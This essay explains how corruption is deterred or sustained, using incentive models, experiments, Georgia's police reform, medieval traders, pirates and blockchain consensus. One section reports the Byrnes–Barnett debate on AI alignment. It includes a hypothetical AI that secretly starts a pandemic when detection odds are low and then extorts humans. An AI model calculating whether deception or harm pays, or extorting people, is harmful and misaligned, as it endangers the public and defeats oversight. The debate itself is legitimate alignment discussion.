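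Some people obey even a pointless rule. In an experiment in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*, participants put balls into one of two buckets. One bucket paid more, and the instructions told them to use the other. Nobody gave a reason for the rule, checked compliance or punished anyone. Some participants obeyed and earned less, while others broke the rule throughout. People who obey in this game also tend to behave better in games where selfishness harms others, so rule-following seems to be partly a stable trait.

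### Paying to punish others

An intrinsic norm-follower also helps enforce the rules, even when this takes time or money or loses them goodwill. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) tested whether people would pay to enforce rules. They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 money units per round. Each unit a student put into a common fund paid 0.4 to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but cost the giver 0.6. In half the rounds, students could then spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else.

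The groups changed every round and no two students met twice, so a student who punished someone could not benefit from that person's later behaviour. Even so, 84% of the students punished at least once. In about three-quarters of the punishments, someone who had given more than average punished someone who had given less than average. Contributions rose over the rounds when students could punish and fell when they could not.

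Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) then ran a similar game in 16 cities, with groups that stayed together for ten rounds. They reported in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* that in some cities, including Muscat and Athens, people also spent a lot on punishing members who had given more than the punisher. Some of this was probably revenge by people who had been fined for giving too little. Such punishment was more common where people disapproved less of tax evasion and similar offences and where the rule of law was weaker. Gächter and Schulz showed in a later presentation that, with punishment allowed, groups in Boston contributed an average of 18 units out of 20 and groups in Muscat 9.9.

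People who are willing to punish others enforce whatever behavior they approve of, even if it is corrupt. In a squad that shares its takings, they may turn on an officer who refuses his share, as Hong Kong's police did with anyone who got in the way of corruption.

People punish strangers less readily outside the laboratory. Loukas Balafoutas and Nikos Nikiforakis (2012) had actors drop litter or block the escalator in the Athens metro, and most bystanders did nothing. Confronting a stranger there can lead to an argument or a fight, while punishing one in an experiment costs a student only a few coins. An officer who reports a colleague risks much more than either the bystander or the student.

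### Who applies for the job

A tax office can end up with dishonest staff even if most citizens are honest. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, asked 669 students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and paid them according to the total they reported. About a third reported totals so high that only one honest person in a hundred would reach them. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang gave the same test to government nurses, and those with suspiciously high totals were more often fraudulently absent from work, which is evidence that the game can predict real misconduct by public employees.

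In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, where students who cheated more in a similar game were less likely to want public jobs. These students cared more about money, and the private sector paid better. In India, by contrast, a government job can offer both secure pay and bribes.

The level of corruption in a service does not always predict whether cheats will want to join it. Corruption is widespread in Russia, yet Jordan Gans-Morse and colleagues (2021) found that Russian students who wanted government careers were less willing to cheat or bribe than their classmates. These studies also record only what students say they want, and many of them will end up in other jobs.

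The Danish results complicate the case for high pay as a safeguard. Barfort and colleagues estimated that higher public salaries in Denmark would attract more dishonest candidates, because current pay deters them. Higher pay might then make each dishonest official behave better but also bring in more of them. This need not happen everywhere. When Mexico's government advertised jobs at randomly varied salaries, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues (2013) found that higher pay attracted more able applicants who were no less interested in public service.

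### Reminders and oaths

Later experiments failed to reproduce two well-known results suggesting that a small reminder could make partly honest people more honest. In one, students who tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a test than students who recalled books they had read. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) organised 25 repetitions and found no such effect. In the other, published in 2012, people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top before starting. The original researchers and others failed to reproduce this in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after outside analysts showed that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments.

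Oaths can increase honesty. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 oaths on more than 21,000 British and American participants in a game about declaring income for tax. Ten of them increased honest declarations by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Participants took the oath just before declaring their income, whereas soldiers and police officers in many countries swear one when they join.

### When controls weaken honesty

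Bruno Frey objected to designing institutions for knaves in a 1997 article, *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*. He argued that when laws treat everyone as a potential cheat, honest people conclude that nobody trusts them, and some stop making an effort. Economists call this effect crowding out. If Frey is right, following Hume's maxim can help to turn honest people into knaves.

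The most famous evidence comes from *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa where parents sometimes collected their children late and a teacher had to wait. Six centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about 3 dollars, for parents more than ten minutes late, and late arrivals roughly doubled. A likely explanation is that parents had felt guilty about making the teacher wait and now thought of the extra time as something they could buy. When the centres dropped the fine after about three months, lateness stayed high.

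In *The Moral Economy* (2016), Samuel Bowles gives an example from Boston's fire department. Firefighters had unlimited paid sick leave until the end of 2001, when the commissioner limited it to 15 days a year and threatened to cut the pay of anyone who took more. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick that Christmas and New Year as the year before, and annual sick days rose from 6,431 to 13,431. The firefighters may have been retaliating against a boss they disliked, which is somewhat different from losing their sense of duty.

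Laboratory findings of crowding out have only partly replicated. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld (2006) gave one player 120 points and let him pass some of them to a second player, who received double the amount he passed. Before he chose, the second player could impose a minimum. When she imposed a minimum of 5, he passed about 12 points on average, compared with 25 when she left him free. Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) repeated the experiment four times. Some players again resented control and gave less, but the reduction was usually too small to cancel the gain from the minimum.

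Defenders of controls reply that the effect of a control depends on how a government presents it. Ireland introduced a 15-cent tax on plastic bags in 2002, after a publicity campaign about litter, and Bowles reports that their use fell by 94% within two weeks. The charge was even smaller than the one in Haifa, but shoppers understood it as a message about what decent people do, whereas the Haifa centres gave parents no such message. Similarly, tax inspectors may take less offence if the service explains an audit as protection for honest inspectors against false accusations than if the audit begins with a search of their desks.

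The strength of a control matters as well. Suppose that a service has H honest inspectors and K who take bribes whenever it pays. A new control deters a share d of the people who calculate, but turns a share c of the honest ones into calculators. Bribery gets worse if

cH(1 − d) > dK

The table shows how many of 100 inspectors take bribes if the weak control deters half of the calculators, the strong control deters 90% of them, and c is either zero or one-third.

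| Honest at the start | No control | Weak control, c = 0 | Weak control, c = 1/3 | Strong control, c = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 70 | 35 | 40 | 8 |

If the weak control offends a third of the honest inspectors, it doubles bribery in the mostly honest service. It nearly halves bribery in the mostly dishonest service, where a third of the honest inspectors is only a few people. Frey's objection is therefore strongest in places like Denmark and weak where almost everyone is already self-interested. The strong control works in both services, but it leaves the mostly honest one with 30 fewer inspectors who would behave without it. If a later government cuts the audit budget, bribery could rise well above the original 10, much as lateness in Haifa stayed high after the fine was removed.

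## Why corruption stays low in some services and high in others

Two police forces can have the same laws, pay and penalties and still differ greatly in how corrupt they are. *Organizational Cultures of Corruption* (2017) points out that corruption varies a lot between organisations within one country, so national laws and culture can't fully explain it. A likely reason is that an officer runs less risk in taking a bribe when many of his colleagues take them too.

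*How corruption may corrupt* (Andvig and Moene, 1990) gives an early economic model of why corruption stays low in some services and high in others. As Tirole describes it in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993), an official has less to lose from corruption when more of his colleagues are corrupt, because he can pay them not to report him.

### A tipping point

Suppose that a bribe brings an officer 2 and punishment costs him 10. The detection probability is 0.4 times the share of colleagues who would report him. If that share is s, he expects to lose 10 × 0.4s, or 4s, so he gains by taking the bribe if

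2 > 4s

An agent gains from taking a bribe when fewer than half of his colleagues report bribery. He refuses if all of them report it, because he expects to lose 4, but accepts if a quarter do, because his expected loss falls to 1.

Officers who take bribes seldom report anyone, because an investigation could expose them too. Suppose that every clean officer does report, and that the self-interested ones do so because the force rewards it or because their superiors would blame them for keeping quiet. If 60% of the force is clean, the average penalty for taking a bribe is 2.4, and the bribe-takers stop. If only 40% is clean, the average penalty is 1.6, and self-interested officers who had been refusing bribes start to accept them. The tipping point is 50%, so corruption spreads when the clean share is lower than that and recedes when it is higher. A clean force and a corrupt one are therefore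 both stable, even if their officers are equally selfish.

Now suppose the force neither rewards officers for reporting colleagues nor blames them for staying silent. Reporting a colleague takes time and loses friends, so only intrinsic norm-followers do it. If they make up 30% of the force, an officer who takes a bribe loses 1.2 on average, however many others are corrupt. The other 70% still gain by taking bribes, so the force can't stay clean even if it starts with no corruption. The table shows the share of officers who take bribes once that share stops changing.

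| Intrinsic norm-followers | If only they report | If all clean officers report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% or 100% |
| 30% | 70% | 0% or 70% |
| 60% | 0% | 0% |

Rewards for reporting can therefore keep a force clean even when few or none of its agents are norm-followers, but they don't clean up a force that is already corrupt, because hardly anyone in it can safely claim the rewards.

A heavier penalty can lower the tipping point. If the penalty is 20 instead of 10, the tipping point is 25%, and the 30% who follow norms are enough to keep the force clean. Larger bribes raise the tipping point. A customs officer who gains 3 from bribes will take them unless at least 75% of his colleagues report, and if he gains more than 4, he will take them even if everyone reports. The same rules can therefore prevent corruption in a records office, where bribes are smaller, but fail to prevent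 it at the border.

Byrnes put the share of norm-followers in a well-run society at about 99%. In this example, 50% would be enough to keep corruption low, but with bribes of 3.6 it would take 90%, so his figure isn't absurd for services where officials can take large bribes.

The evidence that real services work this way is mostly indirect. Barfort and colleagues, who studied which Danish students want public jobs, noted that researchers had long suspected that corruption sustains itself, because differences in corruption between countries last so long. But they thought the mechanism was unclear and lacked empirical support. They proposed that a corrupt service attracts dishonest applicants, who then keep it corrupt.

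### Reputations that newcomers inherit

Corruption can also outlast the people who started it. In Tirole's model, honest officials never take bribes, dishonest ones always do, and opportunists weigh the bribe against their reputation. A superior decides whether to trust each official with a desirable post. He knows only part of the official's record, so he also considers how people in that service usually behave.

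Suppose that 40% of officials are honest, 10% are dishonest and 50% are opportunists, and that half of those who have taken bribes have records that look clean. In a clean service the opportunists behave well, so an official with a clean-looking record has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%, chance of behaving honestly. In a corrupt service the opportunists take bribes, and the chance is only 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 57%. A superior who wants to be 80% sure will trust such an official in the clean service but not in the corrupt one. Opportunists in the corrupt service therefore gain nothing from a good record, so they take bribes, as their superiors expect.

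Tirole then considered the effect of a single bad year, such as one when a government stops paying its officials and all the opportunists take bribes. When pay resumes, these officials already have something to hide and less to gain by stopping. The next year's recruits have done nothing wrong, but superiors can't tell them from older colleagues and don't trust them either. If staff turnover is slow, recruits would have to refuse bribes for years before anyone trusted them, so they take bribes too, and later recruits face the same suspicion.

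A one-year crackdown doesn't reverse this. Bribery falls during it and then returns, because superiors are still suspicious. Tirole presented this as an example and did not prove that corruption always rises more easily than it falls. If he is right about officials with something to hide, Hong Kong's amnesty had the practical advantage of giving them a reason to stop.

An official who extorts bribes may want a reputation for refusing people who don't pay. If he issues a permit without a bribe, later applicants may hear about it and offer him nothing, so he may refuse the permit even if this causes him some trouble. Where applicants never offer bribes, he has no such reason to refuse.

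Promotion can also keep a service corrupt. A corrupt manager prefers subordinates who pass him a share of what they take and who can't denounce him without exposing themselves, so honest people find it hard to get promoted. Tirole and the researchers in Kinshasa both concluded that a campaign against corruption should go after senior officials.

### Laws that most people break

Tips from insiders and other informants expose many frauds. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017), in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, cite figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners for 2014, in which tips first exposed 42.2% of frauds and law enforcement agencies only 2.2%.

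In one model, people are paired at random, as police officers might be for a patrol. Each person is better off if his partner behaves much as he does. For example, an officer who takes small bribes and one who takes none would be uncomfortable working together. The law sets a limit on bad behaviour. Anyone within the limit gains by reporting a partner who exceeds it, but a person who exceeds it himself can't report without getting caught. If everyone else obeys the law, an offender's partner is sure to report him, so widespread obedience is stable. Widespread law-breaking can also be stable unless the fine is high enough.

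A very strict law can make matters worse. Suppose a clean police force bans all gifts, and 60% of its officers keep accepting free coffee. Those officers can no longer safely report a colleague who takes bribes, so the share who report falls from 100% to 40%. In the example above, that drop is enough to make bribery profitable.

Acemoglu and Jackson therefore favour tightening a law gradually, so that most people obey at each stage and remain willing to report those who don't. *Social norms and enforcement laws*, a short summary of their work, gives the example of smoking bans, which began in places such as restaurants and cinemas, later covered offices, and changed what people thought normal as they spread.

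The model leaves out hush money, which matters a lot when officers are self-interested. Silence is harder to buy when more people know about the corruption, as with tax fraud in a firm, so the threat of being reported should deter officers more in a large, mixed station than when they work as partners who share a car every night.

### Reform when nobody wants to enforce it

The people with the power to push a corrupt service past its tipping point often profit from its corruption. In *Why Anticorruption Reforms Fail* (2013), the political scientists Persson, Rothstein and Teorell blamed this for the poor record of reform in very corrupt countries. Drawing on interviews in Kenya and Uganda, they argued that most reforms assume a principal who wants honest service and lacks only information or tools. If ministers and senior officers take bribes too, nobody uses the new tools. They argued that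 corruption in such places is better understood as a collective action problem, in which each person gains little by being honest alone.

In *Grappling with the "real politics" of systemic corruption* (2018), Marquette and Peiffer replied that critics misread the theory of principals and agents, which assumes only that principals have interests, not that they have principles. The theory can therefore describe a police chief who takes a share of the bribes and so has no interest in stopping them. A service can have two problems at once, with officers who distrust one another and a chief who ignores what they do.

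One view is that groups need more than trust to cooperate. Transparency International promotes integrity pacts, in which a government and the firms bidding for a contract promise not to bribe or collude, and an outside monitor watches the process. These pacts run into difficulty if information stays secret, officials keep changing jobs or the government isn't committed.

Marquette and Peiffer also argued that corruption lasts because it solves problems for people, much as bribes in Kinshasa helped pay for police fuel. In a 2019 response, *Getting the basic nature of systemic corruption right*, the three political scientists accepted that corruption might help individuals in the short term but said it still harmed society as a whole. They feared Marquette and Peiffer's argument would give corrupt elites an excuse to carry on.

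Another objection is that people might pay bribes even if they trusted others not to. Some supporters of the collective-action view compare corruption to an assurance game, in which everyone prefers to cooperate as long as others will. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Corruption Is Not Mainly an Assurance Problem* (2019) gives a hypothetical example of 100 firms that all pay bribes for government contracts. Their managers agree to stop, which would leave each firm with about the same market share and higher profits. Some managers would then notice that a secret bribe is especially profitable when no competitor is paying one. Once they cheat, the others feel foolish for keeping the agreement.

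This objection seems right for self-interested officials. In the police example, if everyone is honest but nobody reports bribery, a bribe still brings 2 and carries no penalty. Officers will refuse bribes only if they expect to be reported and punished, so expecting others to be honest is not enough. The blog also notes that people who say they bribe only because everyone else does would say so whether or not they would stop if others did, so interviews are weak evidence of whether they would stop.

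Even so, the blog accepts that corruption encourages more corruption, so punishing some offenders can lead many others to act honestly because they no longer expect to lose out to cheats. But this requires someone who is willing to start punishing offenders.

### Georgia's new traffic police

In Georgia, that person was Mikheil Saakashvili. Mass protests followed irregularities in the parliamentary elections of November 2003 and forced the president to resign. In January 2004, Saakashvili won more than 90% of the vote in the election to replace him, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 2004* (2005), and he made fighting corruption a priority.

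Georgia's police were an obvious target for reform. In an August 2003 survey, 70% of respondents said that most or almost all officers were corrupt, according to *Police reform in Georgia* (2010), a brief from the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre. Officers were poorly paid, and those who had bought their jobs had to recover the money.

Georgia's government dismissed some 16,000 officers, with especially heavy cuts in the traffic police, and hired new people for a renamed patrol police. The Centre for Public Impact describes a 2004 pilot in the capital, Tbilisi. In October 2004, monthly pay rose from 80–90 lari (about 40 euros) to 350–500 lari (150–210 euros). Unlike Hong Kong's police, the dismissed officers did not revolt, perhaps because the public was so strongly against them.

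Managers also tested the new officers. A World Bank book, *Fighting Corruption in Public Services*, reports that an officer's partner might be a colleague working undercover, which the officer would discover only if he broke a rule. One investigator drove at night with a broken headlight and offered 20 lari to the officers who stopped him. Another went to a police station and reported domestic violence to see whether anyone would follow it up. The ministry fired officers who took bribes.

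The pay rise probably made these tests much more effective. If an officer could earn 90 lari a month elsewhere, his job paid at least 260 lari a month more, or 6,240 over two years. By the wage formula, about a 0.3% chance of being caught would then be enough to make him refuse a 20-lari bribe. Ghana also raised police pay sharply, but its officers had little reason to fear dismissal.

Georgia's reputation improved quickly. It ranked between 124th and 128th of 133 countries in Transparency International's index in 2003 and 68th of 178 in 2010, according to Osmanov's *Police Reform in Georgia*. *Fighting Corruption in Public Services* reports that in a survey of 86 countries, only Finland's police scored better than Georgia's. These rankings measure perceptions. The book also says that petty bribery on the roads had disappeared, though it calls its evidence for this anecdotal.

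A tipping point could explain why such a large purge worked. Suppose 90 of 100 officers are corrupt and all clean officers report corrupt colleagues. If the government replaces 30 of the corrupt officers with clean recruits, only 40 officers are clean, and the recruits soon start taking bribes. If it replaces 50, 60 officers are clean, and the remaining 40 stop taking bribes. The new name and uniforms may also have helped the recruits escape their predecessors' reputation, since drivers could see that these were different people.

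Acemoglu and Jackson's advice to move gradually concerns stricter laws for the same people. Georgia's experience doesn't contradict it, because Georgia replaced the people. But Georgia also changed pay, supervision and training at about the same time, and no comparable force went without the reforms, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

Officers' norms may not have changed as fast as their conduct. A recruit who refuses a 20-lari bribe may be proud of his honesty, or he may suspect that his partner works for the ministry. The government could have found out only if it stopped testing officers and watched what happened, and it had good reason not to. Drivers may also have changed their habits, since offering money to a patrol officer had become risky and usually pointless.

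People soon complained of other abuses. In late 2004 a patrol officer shot and killed Amiran Robakidze. Caucasian Knot's *Patrol police of Georgian MIA already differs in nothing from "pre-revolutionary" GAI* (2007) relayed a Georgian newspaper's report that patrols stopped people at night without grounds, fined them for nothing and detained those who complained.

Saakashvili's party lost power in 2012, after videos of guards abusing prisoners caused a public outcry. Bribery on the roads does not seem to have returned to its old scale under the next government, which suggests that the change no longer depended on the president who began it. But in late 2024 police beat people protesting against that government's decision to suspend talks on joining the European Union, and Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on the interior minister. The reform had given the ministry closer control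 over its officers, which helps against bribery but gives no protection when the ministry's leaders want officers to abuse their powers.

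## Rules for a population of self-interested agents

Georgia's undercover tests could keep a selfish patrol officer honest, but only because his managers wanted to catch him. If nearly everyone were self-interested, the managers and the ministers above them would consider selling the test schedule. Steven Byrnes argues that no society has ever had rules that would work under those conditions. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who debated him online in December 2024, thinks law and trade can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish agents.

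### Byrnes's argument

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says that people who design cryptocurrencies often assume that everyone is a potential thief and that any group may be colluding against any other. Byrnes thinks hardly anything outside a computer can work this way. Someone buying a burglar alarm would have to ask whether the installer will rob them and, if the company has a good reputation, whether the people vouching for it are in league with it. A government would have the same doubts about the soldiers who hold the weapons, the clerks who count the votes and the programmer who wrote the tax website.

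Byrnes therefore thinks real societies are stable because of norms, backed by adequate institutions. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes psychological evidence for part of this view. It reports that people who adopt a norm often become motivated to enforce it as well as obey it.

He gives two reasons for thinking that institutions alone wouldn't be enough. First, capable selfish people already get around them. His main example is a former boss he considers a sociopath, who became head of research at a major American university and sometimes holds powerful government posts. Second, outsiders have often given corrupt, distrustful countries good constitutions, and these countries did not become like Switzerland.

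Without norm-followers, a society would need self-enforcing rules that hold even against the enforcers, and against a large coalition whose members agree to switch to another arrangement because they would all be better off. Byrnes says people have never had such rules and calls inventing them "a pipe dream", though he allows that superintelligent AI systems might manage it among themselves.

His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion. The story of the boss shows that a selfish man can do well at a university, but not what would happen to a university full of such men. The constitutions may have failed because people in corrupt countries expected everyone else to ignore them, whatever their norms. In the tipping-point example, a clean police force and a corrupt one were both stable even though their officers were equally selfish.

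Restraining the enforcers with rules is harder, because pay and audits both depend on someone acting on the auditors' findings.

### Barnett's reply

The debate took place in the comments under Barnett's (2024) post *Consider granting AIs freedom*, where he proposed letting AI systems that plan and act on their own hold property and sign contracts. Byrnes objected on December 8, and the two exchanged long comments until December 12. Byrnes's 99% figure for honest officials comes from his last comment, and he reused it in his essay a year later.

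Barnett's example is an AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it steals, humans may shut it down, and then it can't make any more. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can buy or make paperclips openly. He thinks nearly all agents would do better by trading under such laws, whatever their goals, except a few that value theft for its own sake.

Barnett explains human honesty in a similar way. He thinks people rarely plan frauds because frauds are rarely worthwhile. When one becomes worthwhile, others copy it, as students did when they found that ChatGPT could write their homework. Societies then change the rules until cheating is no longer worthwhile, for instance by making students work under supervision.

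Byrnes answered with the example of an AI system that could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic, with a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth on average. The chance of getting caught would have to exceed 50% to deter it.

Barnett had cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational opponents go to war only when they fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer. Byrnes pointed out that the bargain may be extortion. The AI system could take money for not releasing the disease and ask for more five minutes later. Barnett conceded this might happen, but thought humans would still end up richer than if the AI systems had never existed.

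Byrnes also doubted that people know how well crime pays. Most have never spent months looking for a safe way to steal, so they can't tell how many opportunities they have missed. This is a fair point, but if 99% of people followed norms for their own sake, a new and safe way of cheating shouldn't have spread so quickly among the students.

The same example also shows a gap in Barnett's argument. Supervised exams work only if the supervisor reports cheats instead of selling them the answers. His legal system also needs police officers and judges, and if they are self-interested too, somebody has to make honesty serve their interests. He expects humans to keep control of the physical world for the near future, so humans would presumably be the enforcers.

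Byrnes accepts that ruthless agents can cooperate if the incentives are right, so the dispute is mostly about whether selfish people can do the enforcing. A few groups have had to enforce rules with little help from a state.

### Merchants and their agents abroad

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders shipped goods around the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt who sent pepper to Sicily needed an agent there to sell it. The agent could run off with the pepper, or sell it and report a lower price than he got. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) argues that the traders solved this problem by forming a coalition. Members passed on news about agents, and none of them would hire an agent who had cheated another member.

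In Greif's model, even a merchant who hasn't lost anything has a selfish reason to join the boycott. Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 500. An agent in good standing expects future work from the whole group that is worth 600 to him, so he won't steal. A known cheat can expect work only from the merchant now considering him, worth perhaps 200. He will steal unless that merchant promises him at least 300 more, so the merchant does better to hire someone else. Unlike the students in the experiments on punishment, merchants don't have to feel angry with the cheat or give up money to punish him.

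The boycott depends on what merchants expect of one another. If they expect others to keep hiring cheats, a cheat has as much to lose as any other agent, and a merchant has no reason to avoid him. The boycott also weakens if replacements are hard to find, because a merchant may then prefer a dishonest agent to none.

Much of the evidence comes from letters that survived in a synagogue in Fustat, now part of Cairo. *The Maghribi traders* (Greif, 2012) describes Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that no one had been repudiated as much as he had and that nobody would go into business with him. He later cleared his name but had little success in rebuilding his connections, so the boycott punished him for an accusation alone.

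In another case, a merchant in Egypt accused his Tunisian agent, Yaḥyā ben Mūsā, of holding back the proceeds of a sale. People who owed Yaḥyā money then refused to pay him. Self-interested people will enforce a rule when they can keep the fine, but they have the same reason to punish an innocent man. Yaḥyā was partly protected because his accuser also had a reputation. The head of the Jewish community in North Africa told him that people remembered this merchant's earlier false claims.

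In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie rejected Greif's account. They found no case that showed a coalition at work and argued that the traders used courts to enforce their agreements, much as European merchants did. Greif replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts. In all the sources his critics cited, he counted only four disputes between merchants and agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim courts. He thinks the courts mattered mainly because they made misconduct public and recorded agreements.

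The letters show that reputation mattered to these traders, but not that they were selfish. Khallūf ben Mūsā sold another merchant's pepper at a low price, later sold his own for more, and shared the gain although no law required it. Greif takes this as a man protecting his reputation, but an honest man who felt bad about the first sale would have done the same. The traders also shared a religion and a regional origin, so a state that copied them couldn't count on the same results from strangers.

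### A judge without police

Gossip works less well among thousands of merchants who seldom meet. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) showed how a private judge could solve this problem even if he couldn't compel anyone to obey.

Suppose two merchants at a fair can each make 10 from an honest deal, but if one cheats, he makes 15 and the other loses 5. Before dealing, each pays the judge 1 to ask whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. Only merchants who have asked may sue later, which gives them a reason to pay. If one cheats, the other sues, and the judge orders the cheat to pay 15. The cheat can refuse, but the judge then records the debt, and nobody who asks about him will trade with him. If he makes four deals a year, refusing saves him 15 but costs him 36 in the next year alone, since each honest deal earns him 9 after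 the judge's fee. So he pays and gains nothing by cheating.

The victim sues because the damages exceed the court fee. Other merchants avoid a man with an unpaid judgment because, with no clean record left to lose, he would probably cheat them. Milgrom and colleagues emphasise that the system has to give merchants a reason to do several things that may each be a burden, including gathering information, giving evidence and paying what they owe.

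A self-interested judge could sell a clean record to a cheat, or threaten to record a false debt against an honest merchant. He earns fees only while merchants trust his records, so he has a kind of wage premium to lose. The risk of losing it would deter him from taking small bribes, but perhaps not one worth more than his future fees.

Historians doubt that the system existed in this form. In *The Medieval Law Merchant*, Kadens calls the story of a separate merchants' law a myth. The model's main example is the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from much of Europe met in the thirteenth century. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie found that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts there. The model still shows that selfish merchants could in principle sustain such a court, but the Champagne fairs are poor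 evidence that they did.

### Captains and quartermasters

In *An-arrgh-chy* (2007), Peter Leeson studied how pirates governed themselves. Pirates had chosen to live by robbery, and they could hardly go to court. Their crews were also too large for gossip to keep order easily. *Governance without government* (2008) reports Leeson's figures for 37 ships between 1716 and 1726. The average crew was about 80, and crews of 150 to 200 were not uncommon.

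Merchant ship owners stayed ashore and gave the captain almost unlimited power over the sailors, partly to protect the cargo from them. Some captains used this power to beat their men and withhold their food. A pirate crew had stolen its ship, so it had no absent owner to satisfy. It still needed a captain with full command in battle, when there was no time for a vote. At other times, an elected quartermaster handed out the food, divided the plunder and punished offenders.

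The crew also elected the captain and could vote him out. In 1718 Charles Vane's men removed him for refusing to attack a French warship, and they chose his quartermaster to replace him. Crews wrote down their rules in articles, which set each man's share, banned theft and promised compensation for injuries. According to Leeson, quoted by Econlib, the articles also limited which punishments a quartermaster could impose.

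The balance of force on board protected these rules. A captain who tried to keep all the plunder would have faced 80 armed men whom he needed to sail and fight. The men who enforced the articles also benefited from them, so they had little reason to betray them for personal gain. This comes close to the self-enforcing rules that Byrnes says have never existed. The evidence is imperfect, since much of it comes from captives' accounts and a popular book of 1724. Pirates may also have felt loyal to their shipmates.

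However, the articles protected only pirates, and the merchants they robbed had no vote. Kinshasa's traffic police also divided what they took from drivers in an orderly way and kept their promises to one another. Selfish agents may therefore be capable of making rules for themselves, but the public needs rules that protect people outside the group.

### Agreement among computers that may lie

Computer scientists have worked out exactly how many traitors a group can tolerate in one narrow task, agreeing on a shared record. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published the best-known version of this result in 1982, as a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan by messenger when some are disloyal.

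Suppose Ann has 100 and tries to pay the same 100 to both Bob and Carol. A group of n computers votes on which payment to record. Up to f of them may be faulty in any way, including staying silent or sending different messages to different members. An honest member can't wait for all n votes, because the faulty members may never send theirs, so it has to act on n − f votes.

If n − f members vote to pay Bob and n − f vote to pay Carol, the two sets of voters have at least n − 2f members in common. An honest member votes only once, so everyone in the overlap must be faulty. The group can rule out this double payment by making sure that the overlap is too big to consist entirely of faulty members:

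n − 2f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

With three members and one traitor, two votes are enough for a decision. The traitor can join one honest member in voting to pay Bob and the other in voting to pay Carol, and both payments go through. With four members, a decision needs three votes. Any two sets of three share at least two members, at least one of whom is honest, so only one payment can succeed. A group of 100 can tolerate 33 traitors.

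Digital signatures stop a traitor from misquoting other members, so a group can tolerate more traitors if messages always arrive within a known time. Messages on the internet can be late, and the limit of one third then applies again.

The proof assumes that the other members follow their program whether or not they gain from it. Just over two thirds of the group must be members of this kind. That is far less than Byrnes's 99%, but the group only has to keep a record. The result gives no protection if every member can be bribed.

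### Deposits that the members can lose

A blockchain is a public record kept by many computers whose owners needn't know or trust one another. Some use money to make selfish owners behave like the honest members in the proof. On Ethereum, one of the largest, an owner who wants to vote on the record must deposit at least 32 ether, its currency. A set of payments becomes final when owners with two thirds of the total deposits have voted for it.

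By the same arithmetic, two contradictory records can both become final only if owners of at least a third of the deposits vote for both. Every vote is signed, so anyone who finds two contradictory votes from the same voter can show them to the network, which takes some of the offender's deposit and expels him. The penalty rises with the number of offenders caught at about the same time, and if a third of the voters cheat together, they lose their entire deposits.

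Ethereum's penalties work in a similar way to Becker and Stigler's bond, but Ethereum destroys most of the money it takes, which removes most of the temptation to accuse innocent people. Two signatures prove the offence, so no inspector has to judge it. Ethereum penalises collusion more heavily than misconduct by one person.

This protection covers only offences that leave such proof. When people vote on a matter of opinion or fact, a common method is to reward those who vote with the majority. Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described in 2015 how someone could corrupt such a vote at no cost.

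Suppose voters earn 10 if they vote with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises 11 to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority.

| A voter's choice | If most others vote for the truth | If most others vote for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10 | 0 |
| False answer | 11 | 10 |

The false answer pays more in both cases, so selfish voters all choose it. They are then in the majority, so the briber owes them nothing. The voters have to believe his promise, but he can lock the money in a blockchain program that pays out automatically.

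The bribe would cost nothing if all voters were purely selfish, but an honest majority can make it expensive. If 60 of 100 people told the truth regardless of payment, the truth would win and the briber would owe 11 to each of the other 40, or 440 in all.

A wealthy person can also buy the votes outright. In April 2022, someone borrowed about a billion dollars in cryptocurrency for a few seconds and used it to acquire more than two thirds of the votes in Beanstalk, a blockchain project. The borrower approved a proposal that handed over the project's reserves and then repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about 182 million dollars. Nobody broke the voting rules, which let someone gain control of the reserves for less than they were worth.

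Ethereum's deposits are harder to borrow for a few seconds, but voting power there can still become concentrated. Lido, a service that makes deposits for customers, accounted for nearly a third of all deposits in 2023. Lido divides the work among many operators, so no one person controlled a third of the votes, but a fault in Lido's rules could have affected all the operators.

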